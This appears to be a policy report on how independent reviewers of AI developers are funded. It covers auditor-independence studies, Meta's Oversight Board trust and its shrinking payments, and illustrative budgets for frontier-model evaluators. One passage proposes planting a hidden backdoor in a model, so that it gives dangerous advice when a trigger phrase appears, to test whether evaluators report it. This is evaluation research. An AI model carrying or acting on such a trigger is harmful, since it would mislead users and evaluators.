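Hope and Langli chose to study private companies in Norway because auditors there faced less risk from a bad audit. Norway had only 40 court cases against auditors between 1945 and 2005. Private clients also attract less attention than listed ones, so a bad audit does less harm to the auditor's reputation. This made q × L in the formula small, so any effect of fees should have been easier to see. With up to 433,176 yearly company records in a single test, they still found no evidence that higher fees led to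 fewer warnings. They think professional ethics and the value of a reputation for integrity may explain why.

These results weaken the idea that every paid reviewer gives in to the client. But the companies being audited paid all the auditors in both studies, so the researchers compared larger fees with smaller ones, not client payment with independent payment. If every auditor were slightly too lenient, whatever the fee, this method would not detect it. It might also have failed in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence there that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so someone looking only at fees might have concluded that higher fees made auditors honest.

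Other studies do find a link. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange, in *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*, examined 1,791 Australian companies, nearly all in financial difficulty, from 2004 to 2013. Auditors who earned more from non-audit services were less likely to issue a going-concern opinion. But they were also less likely to warn about companies that survived, and less likely to miss companies that collapsed.

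Auditors who also do consulting work for a client may issue fewer warnings partly because they know the client better and can tell whether it will recover from financial trouble. An oversight body could also become less critical of a company because it has come to know the company better. Someone has to check what happened afterwards to tell whether the reviewers were better informed or more lenient.

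The wider research is just as mixed. Geiger and colleagues review American studies that found no link between non-audit fees and warnings in the early 2000s, one that found fewer warnings in 2004 to 2006, and another that found no link among companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013. British results also conflict, and a study of German manufacturers found no overall effect.

Financial auditors may have better reasons to resist pressure from clients than pollution auditors in Gujarat did. A large audit firm that loses one client still has many others who value its reputation. An oversight body with a single funder has no other clients to pay for its honesty, and its staff could lose their whole income if the funder withdrew, which makes V large.

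### What is known about AI evaluators

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of what AI evaluators report when developers pay them and what they report when someone else does.

The closest research concerns who controls the money, computing and model access that evaluators need. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on documents from twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. African teams often supplied data, languages and test questions while institutions elsewhere controlled the infrastructure. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the documents do not show Kenya running any of the models.

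Projects whose teams designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This result partly follows from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues counted being able to keep testing without risking access as part of independence. They also discuss Meredith Whittaker's earlier research on how researchers who rely on industry resources may feel pressure to avoid findings that could endanger future access. That pressure could plausibly lead evaluators to avoid certain subjects, but Adan and colleagues examined how evaluators obtained their resources, not whether dependent evaluators missed more problems.

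Evaluators can also have a stake in a developer's success. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. It proposes barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and having everyone else involved disclose their shares. It also proposes waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling other services to an audited company. These safeguards are sensible and mostly borrowed from established kinds of auditing, but nobody has measured how much they would change the findings of AI audits.

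Disclosure could at least produce some data. AEF-1, a standard for third-party AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. If enough evaluators followed the standard, researchers could compare the reports of dependent and independent evaluators on the same models. The comparison could still be skewed, because developers might send their safest models to the strictest evaluators or hire lenient ones when they expected trouble.

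An experiment would give a clearer answer, though repeating the Gujarat experiment would be hard with only a handful of frontier developers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that suits AI better, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Researchers could train a model to have a hidden fault, such as giving dangerous advice when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and give copies to several evaluation teams. They would tell a random half of the teams that the developer would award the next contract, and the other half that an outside fund would. If the first group reported the fault less often, control of future money would be the likely reason. The test would cost far less than a full audit of every model, and no developer would have to hand over its newest system.

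### The Oversight Board's public criticism of Meta

Meta's Oversight Board depends on Meta for future payments but still criticises the company. In 2025 it criticised Meta's overhaul of fact-checking and urged the company to consider the plan's "potential adverse effects", according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. It objected to Meta's plans again after the company extended its funding in May 2026. That September, Meta was testing Community Notes, which are explanations written by users, in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checkers. The board said the notes were not a sufficient substitute and could lead to harm, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). It wanted Meta to keep the fact-checkers as well.

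In an October statement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) criticised what they called "recurring enforcement failures" before elections. Meta had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition in the United States, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election campaign. The co-chairs asked why Meta's systems for preventing mistakes had not caught the first error. They also complained that Meta had still not published measures of how well its election work performs, which the board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election.

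These statements show that fear of losing money did not silence the board. They count against any claim that a company's funding makes open criticism impossible. How much more they prove depends on what Meta lost as a result of each one.

The October criticism was fairly easy for Meta to accept. The company blamed the restrictions on errors in its own systems, as Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, and a reviewer takes little risk by criticising a mistake that the company admits. The statement on Community Notes is better evidence of independence, because Meta had chosen that policy and wanted it to become standard. But neither statement was a ruling, and Meta was free to ignore both.

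The board's formal decisions also cost Meta relatively little, since its rulings concern particular posts and its wider policy recommendations are generally not binding. A reviewer with the power to hold back a frontier model could cost a developer a large part of a year's revenue, which would give the developer a much stronger reason to retaliate. The Oversight Board's willingness to speak up therefore doesn't show how such a reviewer would behave.

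In 2025, the board was working under a three-year commitment that Meta had made the year before, and in the autumn of 2026 it had funding for a little over two more years, so it was not about to run out of money on either occasion. Its work in the months just before Meta decided on the new payment would be a better test.

A board may also gain from disagreeing publicly. If it never criticised Meta, journalists and human rights groups would soon stop taking it seriously, and well-known members might leave to protect their reputations. We would therefore expect some public criticism even from a board that was influenced by its funding but careful about which disputes it took on, as well as from one that was free of influence.

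The share of recommendations that Meta adopts is weak evidence for the same reason. According to MediaPost, the board made over 300 recommendations from 2020 to 2025, and Meta implemented about 75% of them. This suggests that the board has influenced the company, but a board can also raise its adoption rate by asking for less.

A board can look more successful by becoming more timid, because dropping costly recommendations raises the share that the company adopts. For example, a board might have 20 easy recommendations, each with a 90% chance of adoption, and 20 costly ones, each with a 20% chance. If it makes all 40, the company should adopt about 22, or 55%. If it drops 15 of the costly ones, the company should adopt about 19 of the remaining 25, or 76%. A better measure would weight each recommendation by its cost to the company and include those the board considered but never made.

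### How to test for avoided subjects

The public can read what the Oversight Board decided, but cannot easily see which cases it turned down or why. A committee of its members chooses the cases, so if the Board wanted to avoid trouble, it could take many disputes over individual posts and few over how Meta makes money from them, without softening any of its rulings.

A gap in the board's work would not prove that it was afraid. Some subjects lie outside its powers, and users may rarely appeal about others. Researchers would need a list of all the eligible cases the board could have taken, with the dates and subjects but without users' names. People who did not know which cases the board had chosen could then score each one for how much an adverse decision might cost Meta. If p is the chance that the board takes a case, the test would be

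log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × C + g × M + h × C × M

where C is the cost score and M is the number of months of funding the board has left. The number to look at is h. If it is positive, the board becomes less willing to take costly cases, relative to cheap ones, as its money runs down. A negative b would be harder to interpret, since costly cases might also be more complicated or less suitable for other reasons.

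Even this test would be limited, because Meta has renewed the board's funding only a few times, and its policies and the board's membership changed over the same years. A drop in costly cases before one renewal could be a coincidence. Researchers could partly allow for this by comparing the cases the board chooses with complaints to Appeals Centre Europe, where users, not reviewers, decide which disputes to bring.

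Other records could reveal slow work and changes in who serves. The board could publish how long it took over each case, including time spent waiting for Meta, so that outsiders could see whether costly cases took longer when a renewal was near. It could keep early drafts of its decisions and let researchers compare them with the final versions after a few years. The trustees could record which candidates for the board they rejected and whether they had publicly criticised Meta. Much of this is confidential for good reasons, but the board could give a few outside researchers access under the same secrecy rules that bind its staff. New oversight bodies for frontier models could keep such records from their first case, when doing so would take very little effort.

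## What happened to Meta's trust when the company's priorities changed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, supported the Oversight Board because he thought his company should not make so many important decisions about speech on its own. By 2025 Meta was cutting back its moderation and spending heavily on AI. The history of the trust's money over those years shows how useful a prepaid fund is when the company that filled it wants to spend on other things.

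### What Meta promised and what it paid

Facebook expected its first $130 million, in 2019, to last about six years, or $21.7 million a year. Less than three years later, in July 2022, the Oversight Board announced another $150 million from Meta, which Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* described as a three-year commitment. Both periods ended in 2025, so it makes more sense to spread the combined $280 million over the full six years, at about $47 million a year, than to count the second commitment alone at $50 million a year.

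In 2024 Meta replaced its lump-sum funding with a promise of at least $30 million a year for three years (Rooprai, 2026, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*). If Meta paid only the minimum, its yearly funding fell 36% from the earlier average. Meta later promised a smaller instalment for 2028, but in April 2026 a source told the technology site Engadget that Meta had handed over only half of it (Engadget, *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*).

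The latest payment is a "top-up" that Meta promised in May 2026. The board did not disclose the amount, but *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), a short news item, reports it as $13 million, citing the technology newsletter Platformer.

| Date of promise | Amount | Period | Yearly rate | Paid into the trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | About six years | $21.7 million | Yes |
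| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years | $50 million | Yes, according to Axios |
| 2024 | At least $90 million | Three years | At least $30 million | Unclear |
| Before April 2026 | Undisclosed | 2028 | Less than in earlier years | Half by April 2026, according to Engadget's source |
| May 2026 | $13 million | To the end of 2028 | About $5 million, on top of earlier money | Promised |

Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, called the $13 million additional when he announced it (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*), so it adds to whatever the trust already held and whatever Meta still owed. Some readers took it for the board's new yearly budget. Value the Markets' *Meta Provides Financial Support to Oversight Board, Ensuring Continued Operations*, for example, treated it as a replacement for the expected annual funding and called it a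 drastic reduction. Spread over the 31 months to the end of 2028, $13 million alone would be a cut of more than 80% from $30 million a year.

It is less clear how much of the $13 million was new. On the day of the announcement, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) repeated Engadget's report that half of the 2028 instalment was still unpaid. If the $13 million was that missing half, the full instalment would have been $26 million, which fits its description as smaller than the others, and Meta would only have kept an old promise. Carozza's wording suggests instead that the money was new, but he did not explain how it related to the unpaid half.

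The published totals also leave it unclear how much of the money promised in 2024 reached the trust. Benzinga (2024) put Meta's payments at $280 million in April of that year, and two years later Engadget wrote "more than $280 million". Two full years of payments at the new minimum would have brought the total to at least $340 million. Engadget may have repeated an old figure.

### How much the board spends

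Section 6.11 of the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board allows but does not require the bank to post the trust's audited accounts online, with some details removed, once Meta has accepted them.

The payments themselves allow a rough estimate of the board's spending. By the end of 2022 the trust had received $280 million, of which it later gave $15 million to Appeals Centre Europe. Yet in May 2026 the board still needed more money to be sure of operating until the end of 2028. Counting from the start of 2020, when the board was hiring its first members and staff, that is nine years. The board's average yearly cost, B, must therefore satisfy

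B > (280 − 15) / 9 ≈ $29 million

Investment income would raise this figure. As a rough upper estimate, if Meta paid the 2024 minimum in full, plus another $30 million for 2028 and the $13 million, the trust would have received $413 million. That would be enough for about $44 million a year after the grant.

Either figure is well above the $20 million a year that Schuett and colleagues reported in 2023. At that rate, the first two payments would have funded the board into 2033, and nobody would have needed to discuss a top-up. If another company used the lower figure to plan funding for a similar board, the money would run out much sooner than expected.

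### Staff cuts while the trust still had money

In April 2024 the board told some employees that their jobs were at risk, according to Recruiting News Network's *Meta’s oversight body prepares to lay off workers* (2024), which carried the opening of a Washington Post report. Stephen Neal, the trust's chair, confirmed "targeted cuts" and said they would let the board concentrate on its most effective work. Meta's $150 million was supposed to cover three years, and about 15 months of that period remained.

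Meta does not employ the staff and could not order these cuts. But Neal also said the board was "fully confident" that Meta would provide more money, which suggests that Meta had not yet done so. Managers who don't know the size of the next payment have good reason to cut costs early. The board also had critics who thought it too slow and cautious, so the managers may have wanted to change the organisation whatever Meta decided. In either case, the money locked in the trust did not prevent the job cuts.

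In April 2026, two years after the earlier layoffs, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that staff were "bracing for another round of layoffs". The May top-up may have prevented or reduced those cuts, but Carozza did not mention jobs when he announced it.

### From the talks of 2025 to the top-up

The dispute over the board's future began in autumn 2025, when the board started talking to Meta about also working with AI companies. The six years of funding promised in the bylaws ran out around the same time. That December, Meta and the trustees amended the trust agreement, apparently to give Meta longer periods in which it could dismiss trustees. No report connects the amendment with the talks, but in the months that followed, the trustees knew that Meta could replace them.

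On March 19, 2026, Meta published its regular report on the board, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The report called the board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" and counted 326 recommendations to which Meta had responded. If Platformer's sources were right, Meta had already cut the board's funding for the year.

In March the board warned that Community Notes, Meta's replacement for fact-checkers in the United States, could "pose significant human rights risks" if Meta expanded them globally, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026). It was milder about Meta's plan to hand more moderation to AI, which it called promising but "not without risk" (Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). The warning on Community Notes is better evidence of independence than anything the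 board wrote in the autumn, after the new payment, because in March Meta had not yet decided whether to pay. But the warning doesn't show whether the board passed over other subjects that month.

Platformer reported on April 2 that Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had reduced the board's funding "significantly" for 2026 and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. The two sides were negotiating, and one option was a split in which the trust would create a new body to do similar work for other technology platforms. Meta had also been sending the board fewer cases and policy questions in recent months.

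Ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option, according to Tech Brew's summary of the same report. But Platformer's sources did not know what the board would have to change to get more money. This matters more than the size of the cuts because it suggests that Meta had attached conditions to the next payment, or that the board believed it had. The conditions could have been harmless, such as lower costs or a smaller staff, but a board that doesn't know them might guess that criticizing Meta less would help.

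Later in April, Engadget reported that Meta had paid half of the instalment for 2028 and had not agreed to let the board work with AI companies. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had committed to funding the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". The board's spokesperson said the board was in "meaningful discussions" with Meta about its future and that no decisions had been made.

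On May 28 Carozza announced the top-up and wrote that it would secure the board's operations through 2028. Meta also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases, consult the board on policy and respond publicly to its recommendations. Meta had already named the same end date in April, so the new money did not extend the board's operations. According to the news item that gave the $13 million figure, the payment did not necessarily change Meta's plan to stop funding the board after 2028.

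Unnamed sources supplied most of the damaging details, including the cut in 2026, the signals about 2027 and 2028, the possible end after 2028, the slower referrals and the half-paid instalment. Meta and the board have confirmed on the record only that they were discussing the board's future and that Meta then promised more money.

The public record supports the unnamed sources on one point. The board needed additional money in May to reach the end of 2028, so either Meta's earlier promise was too small to cover the board's costs until then or Meta had reduced it.

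### Why Meta may have wanted to pay less

Platformer linked the cuts to Meta's efforts to save money for AI data centres and chips. Three weeks after Platformer's report, Meta told employees that it would lay off 10% of its staff, about 8,000 people, on May 20. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reported that Meta wanted the layoffs to offset its heavy spending on AI. Meta also decided not to fill 6,000 open jobs (Ruwitch, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, 2026).

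The board's budget is too small to matter to that effort. If the average employee costs Meta $300,000 a year, an illustrative figure, the layoffs would save $2.4 billion a year, 80 times the board's $30 million minimum. Still, a finance department that has to find savings everywhere may cut small budgets as readily as large ones, especially those with few defenders inside the company. The board had lost its best-known defender in 2025, when Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, left.

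Meta's shift to automated moderation is a more specific explanation. The company plans to use fewer human moderators and more AI, and its managers may see less use for a board that spends months on a single post. But automation could just as well make the board more useful, since a mistake in an automated system can affect many posts before anyone notices. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed to serious doubts about whether AI can understand humour, culture and legitimate political criticism, particularly in languages with little training data. Even if automation explains why Meta values the board less, it is a poor reason to review fewer of Meta's decisions.

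In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed Meta's rules on hate speech, saying that earlier moderation had led to too much censorship. Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice before major policy changes, but it didn't this time. Because Meta wanted to remove fewer posts, it had less need for a board to share the blame for removing them.

This change of direction cannot explain the whole decline, though. The board announced its first known staff cuts in April 2024, and Meta promised the lower minimum of $30 million around then or later that year, both before Zuckerberg changed the rules. Meta may have been losing interest for some time, or it may have thought the board needed less than $47 million a year.

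The board's output gives some support to the second possibility, at least for its early years. By July 2022, after about two years of hearing appeals, it had made 25 binding decisions, or roughly 13 a year. By April 2026 it had published more than 200, a rate of roughly 47 a year since July 2022, although some later decisions may have taken less work than the first ones. In 2022 it was reasonable to call the board slow and expensive. That criticism was weaker by 2026, because the board was making more decisions a year even though Meta was promising less.

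Meta may also have been punishing the board. In April 2025 the board publicly accused Meta of changing its rules "hastily", and the reported cut followed within a year. Neither Engadget nor Tech Brew reported evidence that the criticism caused the cut, and Meta kept praising the board in public. The motives the press reported are enough to explain the cut without revenge, but outsiders cannot rule revenge out because Meta does not have to explain its decision.

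A company's motive for cutting a reviewer's funding makes little difference to how similar bodies should be protected from cuts. Losing a third of its income can limit what a reviewer does for the public just as much when the company's priorities have changed as when the company is punishing it. The motive matters more for the reviewer's behaviour, since staff who believe that criticism led to a cut will be more careful about criticising the company again.

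### Whether the lock held

Meta's money stayed in the trust, and no report suggests that Meta took any of it back or used its power to swap the trust's cash for other assets. By April 2026 Meta had paid half of the 2028 instalment, which put that money out of its reach more than 20 months before 2028 began. If Meta had abandoned the board that spring, the trustees could have kept spending what they had.

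The lock protected the budget much less. Between 2024 and 2026, the board lost staff, Meta promised it less money per year, and, if Platformer's sources were right, the board's funding fell again. Meta could do all of this without breaking the trust agreement.

The change from a lump sum to a yearly minimum made it easier for Meta to cut the budget. In 2022 Meta committed $150 million in a single contribution. The later money seems to have come in instalments, and Meta could hold back each one until it was due. The board then had a multi-year guarantee for most of its income and a trust for the rest, though people still called the whole arrangement a trust.

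A cut from $47 million to $30 million in 2026 would feel drastic to the staff but still meet the guarantee's 2024 minimum. If the three-year guarantee runs from 2025 to 2027 and Meta was already paying $30 million, any further cut in 2027 would break it. Whether the board could do anything about that would depend on whether Meta made the promise in a contract.

The secured funding ends before new members' terms do. Someone appointed in June 2026 for the usual three years would serve until June 2029, six months after the funding ends.

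Supporters of the trust can still make a good case from this record. The board has survived the departure of its main champion, a reversal of the policies it was helping to shape, and company-wide layoffs. Carozza announced the new funding eight days after the date set for those layoffs. Meta dropped its American fact-checking programme, which had no trust, in January 2025. OpenAI's superalignment team, which had only a public promise, lasted less than a year.

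The trust probably also helped by making the board awkward to close. Ending an internal programme saves a company the rest of that year's budget, but closing the board would not have saved Meta any of the money already in the trust. Meta would also have had to explain why it was closing a board that it had just praised and that still had money. At that point, $13 million was a cheap way to postpone the decision until 2028. Press coverage may also have contributed to the payment, which came eight weeks after Platformer revealed the talks.

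### Looking for other companies to pay

As of March 2026, Meta was still the trust's only contributor, which Just Security called a vulnerability. The board had wanted other contributors for years, and Meta had long encouraged it to find other sources of money, according to Platformer. Board member Suzanne Nossel told Engadget that the board's founders had thought it might work across the industry. In 2024, the year of the first staff cuts, the board was exploring work for other platforms and funding under the European Union's Digital Services Act, as Benzinga noted. That effort led to money for Appeals Centre Europe, but the Centre's fees fund only the Centre.

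AI companies then looked like the most promising customers. Carozza told Engadget in December 2025 that the board had held "really preliminary" discussions with some of them, and an unnamed source said a few had privately been open to the idea. As of April 2026, no company had publicly expressed interest.

Board members have still made their case in public. After Anthropic published a constitution setting out how its model Claude should behave, the board published a long analysis in which Nossel argued that Claude needed outside oversight too. She denied that this was a direct pitch to Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* credited Anthropic with doing more than many of its peers to ensure independent accountability, and argued that overseers should publish their decisions and explain how they reach them.

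In July 2026 the board published a study of other companies' models, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The board warned that leading models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). The Verge listed the global application of repressive laws as a key finding. On October 1 the board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

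The search for customers creates its own conflict of interest, because the board is judging the products of companies that it hopes will pay it. It criticized them in July, which suggests that it was not trying to flatter anyone. But a finding that AI models need outside review also helps a board that wants to sell it, so readers should check the study's methods as carefully as they would a company's own research.

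Under the trust agreement, the trust can fairly easily accept money from another American company, and Meta has no veto. Contributors do take on one obligation under Section 2.1, which commits them and their platforms to "intend to follow the Oversight Board's individual content decisions".

That clause suits a social network better than a chatbot. A post stays the same while the board discusses it, and the company can restore or remove it afterwards. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a ruling on one answer doesn't affect later ones unless the developer changes the model or its instructions. Advice on its rules would be more useful to an AI company, but the clause does not require the company to follow that advice.

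It would be harder for the board to work for other companies than for the trust to accept their money. The trust's purpose leaves room for other social networks and arguably for the rules on what a chatbot may say, but section 2.1 describes the board as advising on Meta's policies. To give the board a wider role, a majority of the trustees would have to amend the board's charter with the consent of Meta and a majority of board members. The trustees also need Meta's consent to form another company or reorganise the existing one.

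| Step | Does Meta have to consent? |
|---|---|
| Accept money from another American company | No |
| Amend the board's charter to cover other companies | Yes |
| Form a new company to work for other platforms | Yes |
| Move the trust's money to a similar trust | Yes |

Meta had readily agreed to changes that let the trust fund a disputes body in Europe, but it had not agreed to these by April 2026. Engadget's source gave two reasons why Meta might hesitate. Board members have heard confidential details about how Meta's moderation works, and some of the board's new customers would be competing with Meta to build the most capable AI. Both concerns are reasonable, and a new body with different members and staff would partly address them, but it would lack much of the experience that makes the board attractive to other companies.

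Meta could solve the legal problem quickly, because section 5.6 of the agreement lets it permanently give up any of its consent rights or assign them to someone else. A narrow release could allow the trustees to set up a separate body for AI companies while Meta kept its rights over everything else.

Until Meta does so, it can reduce its own payments and also prevent the board from earning enough elsewhere to replace them. A frontier developer that sets up a similar trust should give up the power to limit outside income at the start, so that the trustees are free to take on other clients. It could still protect its secrets with a confidentiality agreement and a waiting period before members advise a competitor.

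## What it costs to review frontier models

Nobody appears to have proposed a yearly budget, staff size or share of revenue for a body that reviews one frontier developer. But researchers have estimated the price of individual audits, and governments publish what they spend on testing models, so a rough budget can be worked out from those figures.

### What the proposals say about amounts

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues wrote that an AI ethics board might need anything from essentially no money to tens of millions of dollars a year, citing Meta's $20 million as an example. They set no target for reviewing frontier models. They noted that most boards have 10 to 20 members and suggested adding members as the workload grows. They knew of no external board that required full-time work and warned that several full-time members could be a significant expense.

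Brundage and colleagues come closer to a price list in *Frontier AI Auditing*, though they call their estimates very uncertain. They give a figure for each of their four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, mostly from outside | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
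| Moderate | Spends months on tests, internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs |
| High | Stays for years, with full access to models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| Very high | Verifies continuously, down to the computing hardware | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

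A January 2026 paper recommends limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers. According to the paper, high assurance might become feasible in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

For high-assurance audits, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. A developer therefore could not pay directly for the most expensive audits. It is unclear whether company money in an irrevocable trust would satisfy this rule. A levy would probably satisfy it more easily, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could pay for much more auditing. They don't suggest a rate, but if a developer had annual revenue of $30 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $30 million a year.

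The most detailed public budget is for a government body, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and develops standards. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited version of its job and $84 million for all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Some members of Congress have proposed similar sums. Representative Jay Obernolte said CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June 2026, he and Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would authorise that amount for each of three years, Tech Jacks Solutions reported. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money.

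IFP's estimate is useful for other reviewers because it gives unit costs. It takes a top civil-service salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by about 1.8 to cover other running costs, which gives roughly $350,000 per employee. It then adds 10% for further overhead. On top of that sum, it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. For n employees, the yearly budget is

budget = n × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ n × $454,000

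By this formula, the limited CAISI would have about 57 employees and the fully equipped one about 185. The estimate for high assurance was several million dollars a year, and five million would pay for about 11 people. They would have to monitor a developer's models continuously, study the models' inner workings and follow the developer's major decisions as they happened. Eleven people may be enough for a lead auditor's own team, but that seems too few for the whole job.

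CAISI does many things that a single developer's reviewer would not need to do, such as following foreign AI and representing the United States in standards bodies. Still, IFP allots $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, and only $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field. IFP expects a test to last many years before it needs major changes. That seems optimistic for frontier models, because a test stops being informative once most new models pass it.

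### What existing reviewers spend

METR is the closest existing example of a small specialist reviewer. On two charity data websites, Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* lists an operating budget of about $8.2 million, reported in 2025, while GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* lists yearly revenue of $14 million. Both could be right, since a charity can raise more than it spends and the figures may come from different years.

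METR has probably outgrown the lower figure. Its website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy staff. At IFP's rates, those 32 people alone would cost about $14.5 million a year. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, more than four times its $17 million grant from the Audacious Project.

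The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger. The British department for science and technology gave it a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) for 2025/26 and planned to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spread this over the last three years of the plan, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

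DSIT reported in its 2025/26 annual report that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. Dividing the budget by the number of models would give a misleading cost per test, because the institute also does research and builds testing software that others use.

CAISI has had far less money. Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, $55 million for AI work, including $10 million for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A $10 million loan spread over two years brought CAISI's budget to about $15 million for 2026. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's limited version. The request came before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which IFP describes as a marked advance in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks.

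All these organisations recruit from a small pool of people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together have a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of frontier AI. They estimate that Apollo Research, a nonprofit known for its tests of deception, has 15 to 20. If six developers each set up their own body with 40 technical staff, those bodies would need 240 people, possibly most of the existing field.

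Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that METR must compete directly with AI companies for staff, because checking a company's safety arguments takes people who know how it trains its models. Staff pay, a reviewer's largest expense, therefore depends partly on what the companies under review offer.

### A worked budget for one developer

The following illustrative budget covers a body that reviews one developer's models and safety practices. In the low case, the body does fairly short reviews and pays its staff government rates. In the high case, it does longer and more frequent reviews and pays more to compete with the developers for staff.

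The number of reviews depends on how often the developer releases models and changes its safety practices. Between March and September 2026, METR published four pieces of work on Anthropic alone: two reviews of the company's own risk reports, a test of its monitoring systems, and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. The low case has three full reviews a year and the high case has six.

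Each review takes 60 staff-weeks of technical work in the low case and 150 in the high case, equivalent to six or fifteen people working for ten weeks. If each person costs $350,000 a year and works 45 weeks, a staff-week costs about $7,800, so staff time would cost about $470,000 in the low case and $1.2 million in the high case. The low estimate falls within Brundage and colleagues' range for limited assurance, and the high estimate is a little above their starting price for moderate assurance.

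Technical staff also have to build tests, investigate incidents and keep up with changes between reviews. Both cases allow as much time for this as for the reviews themselves. If R is the number of reviews a year and w is the staff-weeks for each, the body needs

N = 2 × R × w / 45

technical employees, which comes to 8 in the low case and 40 in the high case. They cost $350,000 each in the low case. The high case uses $600,000, a guess at what it might take to attract people who could work for a developer. IFP acknowledges that its flat rate understates the cost of senior technical staff.

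Computing costs depend on how testers design a review. Agents don't always succeed or fail consistently, so testers have to repeat each task. They also need to try several versions of a model, for example with and without its safeguards. The cost of one review is

computing = tasks × attempts × versions × cost per attempt

With 100 tasks, five attempts at each, two versions and $100 per attempt, the total is $100,000. With four versions and longer tasks that cost $500 per attempt, it is $1 million. METR reports that agents can now finish some software projects that would take a human expert weeks, and a single attempt at one of these might cost far more than $500. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant that the research group received for its computing budget in July 2026.

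The remaining figures are rougher. Secretariat staff cost $250,000 each. Members work part-time for either $50,000 or $200,000 a year, and the higher figure is in line with the six-figure pay reported for Meta's board. The budget for outside experts covers one audit at the bottom of the price range for limited assurance in the low case, and three audits at the starting price for moderate assurance in the high case.

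Secure facilities include locked rooms, separate computers and people to protect them. The cost figures for these are guesses, but the expense is necessary. METR had two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. A body that held a developer's unreleased model or internal documents would be a more attractive target.

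| Item | Low case | Cost ($ million) | High case | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 8 at $350,000 | 2.80 | 40 at $600,000 | 24.00 |
| Secretariat | 3 at $250,000 | 0.75 | 10 at $250,000 | 2.50 |
| Members' pay | 8 at $50,000 | 0.40 | 12 at $200,000 | 2.40 |
| Outside experts | 1 audit at $300,000 | 0.30 | 3 audits at $1 million | 3.00 |
| Computing | 3 reviews at $100,000 | 0.30 | 6 reviews at $1 million | 6.00 |
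| Secure facilities | Small secure office | 0.50 | Larger site with its own security staff | 3.00 |
| Other overhead | 10% of staff costs | 0.36 | 10% of staff costs | 2.65 |
| **Total** | | **5.41** | | **43.55** |

Technical staff affect the total most. Raising only that item from its low-case to its high-case level adds about $23 million, including overhead, or 61% of the difference between the two totals. Computing adds $5.7 million, and no other item adds more than $3 million.

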